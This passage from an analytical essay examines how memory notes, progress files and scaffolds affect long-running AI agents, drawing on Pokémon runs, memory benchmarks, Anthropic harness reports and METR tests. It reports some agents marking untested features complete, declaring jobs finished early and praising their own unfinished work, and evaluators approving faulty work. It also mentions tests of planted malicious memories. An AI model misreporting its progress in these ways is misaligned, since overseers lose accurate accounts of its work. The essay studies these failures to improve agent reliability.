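4. It acts on the note, and so avoids the actions that could have proved it wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet went through all of these in early 2025 while playing Pokémon Red. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited. According to the blogger justismills, Claude blacked out inside Mt. Moon and concluded, for no clear reason, that it had woken up on the far side of the cave. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals.

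After that, whenever Claude was in the cave, it assumed it had gone backwards and tried to leave the way it had come in. It also wrote a strategy file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and deliberately let its whole team faint at least eight times in a row. Each time, it woke at the Pokémon Center, celebrated success, and then walked into walls looking for a road that wasn't there. A thorough search of the cave would have exposed the mistake, but an agent has no reason to search a cave it believes it has cleared.

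The critic that reviewed Claude's notes strongly agreed that Claude had got through. It may have judged the notes mainly by whether they were consistent with each other, which false notes can be. Checking the note against the location that the scaffold gave Claude might have worked better.

Claude eventually got out of Mt. Moon after a little under three days, compared with a little over three in its previous run, when it had a simpler memory system. justismills thinks the new system made exploring more efficient but also produced the blackout strategy. If so, the new system partly replaced one problem with another.

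Memory software can also remove doubts that someone expressed. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations. Given a tentative remark that a user called Alice had become an administrator, both products always stored it as a plain fact, whereas a store that kept the original wording never did.

Kwon then showed different wordings of the memory to five models that had to approve or refuse Alice's requests. Her true clearance was low. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When it said she was "probably" one, two Claude models wrongly approved none, and the other three wrongly approved between 24% and 40%. The rates depend on which requests Kwon included, but the wording clearly affected them.

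Notes can also become outdated. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator, but she lost the role in a session that the memory software did not process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When her loss of the role came up in the same session as the request, it wrongly approved none.

A stored rule can override what an agent works out for itself. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. When asked only for the total, the agent identified 61 as the right answer but still doubled it and answered 122.

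### The Power Plant loop

Karten and colleagues document a longer chain of errors in an appendix to *Continual Harness*. On 29 August 2025, Gemini was playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy and wanted to reach the Power Plant. It decided to use Fly, a move that carries the player to a chosen town, but kept moving past the option it wanted in the menu. So it deleted an old menu tool, wrote a new one, and stored an instruction that it must use the new tool and "trust its output".

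To run the tool, the agent had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons to press. It put "Down" there instead, because it expected to scroll down a list of towns. The program ignored the tool, pressed Down and handed control back to the agent. The agent had expected the tool to choose Down, so it recorded that the tool was working. It sent the same call 842 times during a stall that lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

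The agent also didn't know that players can't fly to the Power Plant in this game. Each of the three causes explains a different part of the stall.

| Cause | What it explains | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool format | The tool never ran, and the agent saw no sign of this | The tool would have run, but couldn't have found the Power Plant in the menu |
| Missing game knowledge | No amount of scrolling could succeed | The agent would have walked, and wouldn't have needed the tool |
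| Stored instruction | The agent kept treating the tool as reliable | The agent might have questioned the tool sooner |

The stored instruction therefore didn't start the loop, but it may have prolonged it. Even that is uncertain, because agents can repeat themselves for hundreds of turns without such a note, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did after it declared its vending business closed. Gemini's recent history was also filling up with identical calls, which could have led it to send more.

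About 200 turns before the stall ended, Gemini completed a self-assessment that its instructions required. One item covered untested assumptions and confirmation bias. The agent correctly identified one assumption, that it could fly to the Power Plant, and planned to test it by scrolling through the menu with the same tool, but it did not check whether the tool was running.

The loop ended when the cursor returned to Lavender Town, where the agent was standing. Gemini concluded that it had seen every destination, left the menu and walked. This took oddly long, because the Fly menu has only about a dozen entries and 842 working presses would have passed Lavender Town dozens of times. It isn't clear from the appendix whether most of the presses did nothing or the agent saw the cursor return repeatedly before it drew the right conclusion.

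By then the run had passed turn 172,000, so the stall took up about 0.6% of it. That's too little to call a breakdown, but a business agent that ignored its customers for that long could do real damage.

### False goals

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses the term "context poisoning" for a related failure (quoted in dbreunig, 2025, *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*). Gemini kept a list of goals while it played Pokémon Blue, and if a hallucination got onto the list, the agent became "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals".

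The best-known hallucination was Tea, an item that exists in a remake of the game but not in the original. PC Gamer partly blames Gemini's fixation on Tea for the length of its first run, but doesn't estimate how many hours the fixation added. It's unclear whether Tea was ever on the goals list, because dbreunig mentions it only as an example of a hallucination that could get there.

A false goal can be harder to disprove than a false fact. If Gemini didn't find the Tea in one building, the Tea could still be in the next. Gemini's scaffold also regularly summarised older messages, so the reason for a goal could disappear while the goal remained. A deadline for each goal, or a note of where the agent had learned about it, might have helped.

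Google also attributes a "black-out" strategy to context poisoning. Gemini let all its Pokémon faint so that it would return to a Pokémon Center, instead of trying to find its own way out. Blacking out costs the player half their money but does get them out of a cave. Gemini's strategy was therefore wasteful but could work, whereas Claude's depended on a false belief about where it would wake up.

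### How errors spread in controlled tests

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini, on long series of separate tasks. One answered questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent saw its stored records of one to four similar tasks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong.

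The table shows how often each agent succeeded, depending on what it added to its memory.

| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed set of correct examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

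Storing everything made two of the agents worse and had no real effect on the third. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved records but corrected the answers in them. The agent immediately did better. When it stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between the two versions kept growing, so the errors in its memory harmed its performance more as the test went on.

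More recent models have the same problem. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had agents write guidance for household and shopping tasks based on their past attempts. Some agents discarded the guidance after each task, and others saved it for later. Saving it lowered the success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout had the largest drop, from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks, which was slightly below its 29.3% with no memory.

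The saved guidance could do harm even if it was true, because it took up space in the prompt and a rule from one task may not fit the next. Wang and colleagues tested false rules directly on another 30 tasks. Their agent solved 7 with no rules, 12 with correct rules and 6 with wrong ones. The drop from 7 to 6 is small enough that it could be luck.

None of these tests used one long run, so they can't show when a note would make an agent break down. In one result, agents may have been giving up. On science tasks, Llama 4 Scout averaged 5.25 model calls per task and succeeded 20% of the time with stored records alone. When it had stored rules as well, it averaged 1.15 calls and succeeded 7.2% of the time. But with rules alone, it made almost as few calls and still succeeded 18.9% of the time, so short attempts didn't necessarily fail.

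Errors can come to fill most of a memory store even when nobody plants them. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent kept reading from a store and writing back to it in good faith until 99% of the store was false.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent reads one record before it writes each new one. If the record is true, the agent writes a false one with probability e. If the record is false, the agent corrects it with probability c. The false share of the store eventually settles at

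e / (e + c)

With e at 2% and c at 10%, about 17% of the store ends up false. If c drops to 0.5%, the share rises to 80%, even though the agent makes new mistakes at the same rate. An instruction such as "trust its output" is dangerous because it can lower c.

### Deleting and checking notes

Deleting records improves an agent's memory only if the agent can tell which records are bad. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had been used at least five times and had led to poor results. When they judged the results against the correct answers, the success rate rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When a language model was the judge, it rose by 0.7 points on health records but fell by 3 points on driving and 7.6 points on network attacks.

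They also deleted records that the agent rarely used. This shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than two points, so most of the records had helped very little.

Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a false rule leaves behind the records of what the agent did while following it, and the agent may infer the same rule from them again. They found that rules associated with failure often came from records made under earlier rules that were also associated with failure. But difficult tasks could also produce this pattern without any error passing from one rule to the next.

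Filtering notes by relevance doesn't catch false ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a memory that someone graduated in 2015, when the year given in the conversation was 2012. The wrong year is just as relevant and recent as the right one, so the method compares each new entry with the text it came from. That should catch misquoted facts, but it would be less useful against Claude's mistake in Mt. Moon, because Claude had misread the situation before it wrote anything down.

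Warning a model that a memory may be false is also unreliable. When Kwon labelled a false memory as unverified, Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong approvals fell from 77% to 18%, but the label made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but all five then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct.

A second source of information worked much better. When Kwon let three of the models check the memory against a staff directory, they decided every request correctly without referring any. The directory was always right, but a real one might contain errors.

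A reader of justismills suggested a similar check for Claude, in which the program would describe the plan to a copy of the model with almost no context and ask whether it made sense. This would probably have exposed the blackout strategy, because Claude has a lot of information about Pokémon. But a fresh copy would have none about last week's deliveries to a particular shop. The reader also suggested a majority vote, which can fail if every copy reads the same false note.

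### Is memory itself to blame?

These faults seem to come mostly from unverified notes rather than from memory itself. In the health-record test, storing only correct answers more than doubled the success rate, compared with storing nothing new. Good notes also helped Claude Opus 4.7 repeat its solutions to the boulder puzzles. An agent can also hold on to a false belief without any notes, as long as the belief stays in its recent history.

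However, the best results in Xiong and colleagues' tests depended on comparing each record with a known correct answer, which an agent running a shop rarely has. When a language model checked the records instead, storing the work it approved helped a lot on the health records task but was still worse than adding nothing on the driving task.

Notes that a model has approved can also do harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen an agent's rules for shopping tasks, which raised the success rate of an agent that stored only rules from 38.7% to 46%. But when they gave the approved rules to an agent that normally kept only records of its attempts, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%. Testing the rules in the environment is a stronger check than a model's approval and might have prevented this drop, though even a true rule can be wrong for a particular task.

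Some of the most useful checks don't require the agent to judge anything. The program could have returned an error when Gemini's tool didn't run, or attached the current location to Claude's note about Mt. Moon.

Better models may also trust their notes less. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most agents trusted malicious memories that testers had planted, but Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them much better. An agent might still find it harder to doubt its own mistakes, because they wouldn't look suspicious.

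Testers could measure how much a note contributes to a stall by restoring a saved game from just after the agent wrote the note, then having the agent continue several times with it and several times without it. For the Power Plant loop, they could also correct the tool format in some runs and tell the agent in others that it can't fly there. If Gemini stayed in the menu just as long without the note's instruction to trust its tool, the note wasn't keeping it there.

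## Do progress files, summaries and memory tools keep working agents on course?

Progress files probably help coding agents stay on course, mainly because the next session can run the software to check whether the file is right. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) explains the method in detail but gives no success rates. In independent tests of other tools, however, elaborate coding scaffolds didn't measurably lengthen the tasks that two models could finish, and four memory systems mostly made a model worse at answering questions about long runs.

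### A project built in shifts

Building a large program takes more text than one context window can hold, so an agent has to work over many sessions. Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a short request, such as one to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, it failed in two main ways, even with compaction.

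The agent often tried to build the whole site at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic site to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's remedy starts with a different prompt for the first session, in which the agent prepares the project for later sessions. In the chat website example, the agent listed more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, with steps for testing each one. Every feature was initially marked as failing. The agent also wrote a progress file and a script that starts the site, and made the first entry in Git, a program that stores every saved version of the code.

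Each later session then follows a routine:

1. It reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
2. It picks the most important feature that is still marked as failing.
3. It starts the site, checks that the basic functions still work, and repairs any that don't.
4. It builds the chosen feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, it changes the mark to passing, saves the code in Git with a description, and adds a summary to the progress file.

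Anthropic's prompt forbids the agent to change anything in the feature list except these marks. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Claude was more likely to overwrite an ordinary text file. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two members of Anthropic's staff, make the same point about JSON in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. But JSON only discourages destructive edits, and nothing enforces the prompt's rule.

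The routine targets both failures directly. An agent that reads a list of 150 failing features can hardly conclude that the site is finished, and limiting each session to one feature keeps the agent from leaving ten half-built. Anthropic says that working on one feature at a time was critical and that browser testing dramatically improved performance.

It gives no numbers for either claim, although the number of working features on the feature list after each session would be an obvious measure. Comparing that number with and without the progress file would show how much the file helped, as long as someone other than the agent tested the features. Anthropic also presents the list, the progress file, the Git routine and the tests mostly as one package, so we can't tell which helped most.

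### Why software suits a progress file

A coding agent that reads "login works" in its notes can check the claim by trying to log in, and the result doesn't depend on what an earlier session wrote.

In the previous section's simple model of a memory store, about 17% of the notes ended up false when the agent corrected 10% of the false ones it read. If running the software raises that correction rate to 50%, the share of false notes drops to about 4%, even though the agent still makes errors at the same rate when it writes notes.

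Initially marking every feature as failing also makes some errors less harmful. If a session forgets to record a success, a later session only wastes some time on a feature that already works. Claude's false note that it had cleared Mt. Moon was a more harmful kind of error, because it kept Claude from searching the cave.

If a session breaks the site and nobody notices at the time, Git lets a later session restore the last version that worked. But a shop agent can't take back a refund or return tungsten cubes that it has already had engraved.

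But tests protect the agent only from errors they can detect. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through its browser tool, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs. Before Anthropic told it to test in a browser, Claude sometimes tested only the code and marked features as complete that didn't work for a user. Such errors can last because later sessions choose their work from the features marked as failing and recheck only the basic functions.

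A feature can also pass its test and still be a bad idea. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the first session could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to implement its design mistakes. The list may therefore have led fewer sessions to stop early but more to build the wrong thing, though nobody has counted either. In Anthropic's newer scaffold, the first agent describes the product only in broad terms and leaves the details for later.

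Anthropic suggests that the method might carry over to scientific research and financial modelling. Financial modelling seems a good candidate because an agent can recalculate a model in seconds. The method is harder to apply to running a shop, where the agent can count its stock but can't rerun last week's conversation with a customer to check what it promised.

Anthropic has tried using a separate process to tidy notes that no test can check. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled job that looks for patterns in past sessions and revises the agent's memories. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that the job can read up to 100 sessions, removes duplicate and outdated entries, and writes a new memory while leaving the original intact.

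This process can compare the notes with the session records, which could expose an incorrectly noted price or date. It would have more trouble catching a note based on a mistaken reading of events, because the records contain the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues found that letting a model decide which memories to delete made two of their three agents worse, so keeping the original is a sensible precaution.

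### Fresh contexts or summaries?

The routine above starts every session with an empty context window, which Anthropic calls a context reset. With compaction, the same agent continues. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, from March 2026, explains why the company first preferred resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would rush to finish as it approached its perceived context limit, which Anthropic calls context anxiety, and compaction alone didn't stop this.

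Resets did, but they use extra tokens and time, and the next agent has only what its predecessor put in the handoff files. If the cola order isn't in those files, the new agent has no record of it, just like the agent that lost it to truncation.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, context anxiety disappeared when the company switched to Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold. But an agent that starts afresh every session might rarely get close enough to its context limit to show this behavior. The better evidence is that Opus 4.5 kept working after Anthropic removed the resets, building whole applications in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

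In the talk, Prabaker instead attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Both accounts come from the same company and largely describe the same experiments. They would probably agree if Anthropic had counted how often each model stopped early, so the claim seems to rest on what its engineers noticed.

Better models also seem to write better summaries, since only the later Opus models did better with a larger compaction budget in the web search test. This supports the decision to drop resets, although finding one obscure fact is a much shorter job than building an application.

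Compaction still loses details. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a fact stays in the context window only if every summary includes it, whereas a file doesn't change until something edits it. Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries can drift, and they kept the shared files after they dropped the resets. They recommend a short description of the project and a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up and whether the fixes worked.

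Anthropic's newer hosted service stores a complete log of the session outside the context window. Every other method requires deciding in advance which text the agent will need, which Anthropic points out is hard to know. With the log, an agent can reread the events before a particular action even if a summary left them out. If the program around the model crashes, a new copy can resume from the last recorded event.

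The PRO-LONG experiment suggests that a full log can largely replace notes. But an agent that has forgotten it ordered cola has no reason to search the log. Requiring the agent to check for open orders before it places a new one would help more than the log alone.

### Parts that a better model made unnecessary

By early 2026, Anthropic's coding scaffold had three agents. A planner turned a short request into a product description, a generator built the product, and an evaluator used the finished program and sent back criticism. The generator worked in sprints of one feature each. Before a sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and one sprint had 27 criteria.

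| Part | Problem it addressed | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish near its limit | Dropped them with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Agents attempted too much at once | Dropped them with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after every sprint | Agents praised their own unfinished work | Moved it to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator built too little from a short request | Kept it |
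| Shared files | Agents and sessions don't share a context window | Kept them |

Anthropic first tried to simplify this scaffold by cutting a lot of it at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so the company switched to removing one part at a time. But it released Opus 4.6 during these tests. The generator then ran coherently for over two hours without sprints, most likely because of the new model. It is still unknown whether Opus 4.5 could have done the same, which a run without sprints on the same request would have shown.

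The evaluator also became less important. It caught significant problems throughout a build with Opus 4.5, but with Opus 4.6 it helped only with the harder parts that the generator couldn't already do reliably. In a music program built with Opus 4.6, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

The evaluator was also a poor judge at first. It would find a real fault, decide the fault was minor, and approve the work, much as Seymour Cash approved most of Claudius's requests. Anthropic had to rewrite the evaluator's instructions several times. Even a good evaluator needs a way to examine the result. In the music program, it could set the tempo and build a drum track, but it couldn't hear, and the staff who listened thought the music was poor.

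In its clearest comparison, Anthropic asked the same model, Opus 4.5, to make a program for designing simple video games, once alone and once in the full scaffold. The lone agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full scaffold produced a playable game with some faults.

The scaffold also cost more than 20 times as much as the lone agent. Prabaker puts the scaffolded run at about six hours and $200, so the lone agent must have cost less than $10. Anthropic could have run the lone agent twenty times for the same money. If each attempt had a 15% chance of producing a playable game, there would be a 96% chance that at least one succeeded. An evaluator would still be needed to pick out a playable game, so a fair comparison would set the full scaffold against twenty lone-agent attempts plus one evaluator.

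The comparison also provides little evidence about breakdown, because the lone agent finished early with a broken program rather than getting stuck or wandering off task. A check before it stopped might have been enough to fix that. Wilson also mentions runs of roughly 30 hours with Sonnet 4.5, but he doesn't name a benchmark that would show how much they achieved.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic gives figures for its memory tool and for context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window. According to He, clearing starts by default at 100,000 tokens and keeps the latest three results. All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells both features.

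The oldest results come from Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in September 2025 alongside Sonnet 4.5. On an internal set of complex search tasks, context editing improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining it with the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. Anthropic doesn't give the scores for any of the three conditions.

If these are relative gains, the memory tool added about 8% to the score with context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). An agent that started at 50% would rise to 64.5% with context editing and 69.5% with both, while one that started at 20% would rise to 25.8% and then 27.8%. The memory tool therefore accounts for much less than the full 39% gain, and it was not tested by itself.

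The baseline may also have been weak. In a separate 100-turn test, context editing let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed because the context window was full, and cut token use by 84%. If agents in the first test also stopped when their context windows filled, any method that removed text might have helped a lot. Comparing context editing with simple truncation would show how much the choice of which text to clear matters.

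A more recent result is easier to interpret because it includes scores for the same model with and without memory. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, another test of web research. But Anthropic doesn't say how many questions it used. The 6.8-point gain would be about one standard error with 100 questions in each condition, which could easily be luck, but almost three standard errors with 800.

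Keeping text out of the context window produced a larger gain in the same report. When Opus 4.6 could write code to filter its search results before reading them, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The same model reached 84% on that test in Anthropic's compaction experiment, which used a different setup. Because one model's score can vary this much between setups, the size of any gain depends heavily on the baseline setup.

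These tests show that managing context can help the same model finish more searches. But they don't involve weeks of work, and a search agent has less chance to be misled by its own notes than an agent that has kept notes for months.

### Do elaborate scaffolds lengthen the work a model can finish?

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an independent test, found no clear benefit from using those two commercial coding scaffolds instead of the ones METR normally uses. It compares them by 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is likely to complete half the time. This measure reflects how much work an agent can finish, regardless of how long the agent takes.

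METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop like the one in MerchantBench. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

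The commercial scaffold wasn't always the more complicated one. Claude Code does more than ReAct because it can start sub-agents to search code or plan. But Codex is a simple loop with long instructions and a better tool for editing files. Triframe, which METR used with GPT-5, is more complicated than Codex. It uses one sub-agent to give advice before every action, several more to propose actions, and others to rate the proposals. This added complexity didn't clearly help GPT-5 either.

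METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair. Claude Code seemed like it might need more tokens, so METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. METR also rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with the METR scaffold that suited its model. If luck affected those preliminary results, the comparison slightly favours METR's scaffolds.

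A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. METR concludes only that the scaffold doesn't make a huge difference, and thinks telling agents not to give up early might improve Claude Code and Codex somewhat.

In one of the transcripts, a planning aid may have caused a new problem. Claude Code instructs the agent to keep a to-do list during long tasks. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model tends to tick items off a list and avoid unticking them. A list can stop an agent from forgetting a step but also make it less likely to go back, though this is a single run.

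METR's finding conflicts with a common view of coding agents. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it by testing models only in its own scaffold. A commenter who appears to work for METR points out in a LessWrong reply that METR has tested both.

The essay's main example is November 2025, when Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code came out together and many users noticed a sudden improvement. Users couldn't tell which was responsible. METR's test suggests the improvement came mostly from the model, at least for work without a human, because Opus 4.5 did about as well in the simple loop as in Claude Code.

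Users may still be right that Claude Code helps them. Companies designed these scaffolds for people who check on the agent as it works, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so they don't test the main purpose of a progress file, which is to let a new session continue a project that earlier sessions began.

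### Memory systems on very long histories

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems with the model held fixed, and the systems mostly made performance worse. In the test, a program plays a guessing game about a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game reveals which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. The program records the clues and search results until the log reaches a set length, between 32,000 and 4 million tokens. A model then answers questions about the log, such as how often a value appeared or which Pokémon fits every clue.

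Fang and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 model with four kinds of memory: a standard search for relevant passages, and A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, which organise memories in more complex ways. The model did better without any of them at most log lengths. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the log grew. Standard search performed much worse, but its results stayed steady.

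They say this is because these puzzles depend on every clue, while memory systems keep or retrieve only some of the text. If an answer needs 20 clues and a system finds each one 95% of the time, it finds all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The logs are also mostly structured data, and software designed to extract facts from conversations handles such data badly.

Another result from the same study helps explain why a progress file might work better. Fang and colleagues estimated how much text a model has to go through to gather the evidence for one answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy when every log was 128,000 tokens long.

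| Question about | Tool results | Text needed for an answer (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's feedback | Long | 536 | 68.2% |
| The game's feedback | Short | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Tool results | Short | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Tool results | Long | 11,440 | 25.3% |

The more text an answer needed, the less accurate the model was, even though the total length never changed. A feature list reduces the amount needed, because a session can read one file to find out what remains to be done instead of piecing the answer together from the records of fifty sessions. The table has only four points, and the questions differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

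The study tests recall, since the models answered questions about finished logs and never had to act on the answers. They also didn't choose what to store, which is where strong and weak models differ most in Pokémon. Reading the whole log, the method that scored best, is impossible once the log outgrows the context window. At 4 million tokens, most agents have to use some kind of memory, even a poor one. A long window doesn't guarantee a good score either. GPT-4.1 averaged below 30 at a million tokens, although Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 at two million.

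*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests memory on records of web agents' work that run to more than 100 million tokens, far beyond any of these windows. It introduces two memory systems. The first improves on standard search by keeping separate stores for different kinds of memory. The second gives a coding agent a set of files, a short guide to their contents and tools for inspecting them. The second was faster and more accurate. Its method is close to what an agent does when it opens a progress file and checks the Git history.

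A direct test of progress files would be fairly simple, because Anthropic has published example code for its scaffold. Testers could have one model build the same website many times, leaving everything in place in some runs, deleting only the progress file before each session in others, and deleting both the progress file and the feature list in the rest. They would then count the working features using browser tests hidden from the agent. If the runs without only the progress file did just as well as the runs with everything in place, the Git history and the feature list would have been enough.
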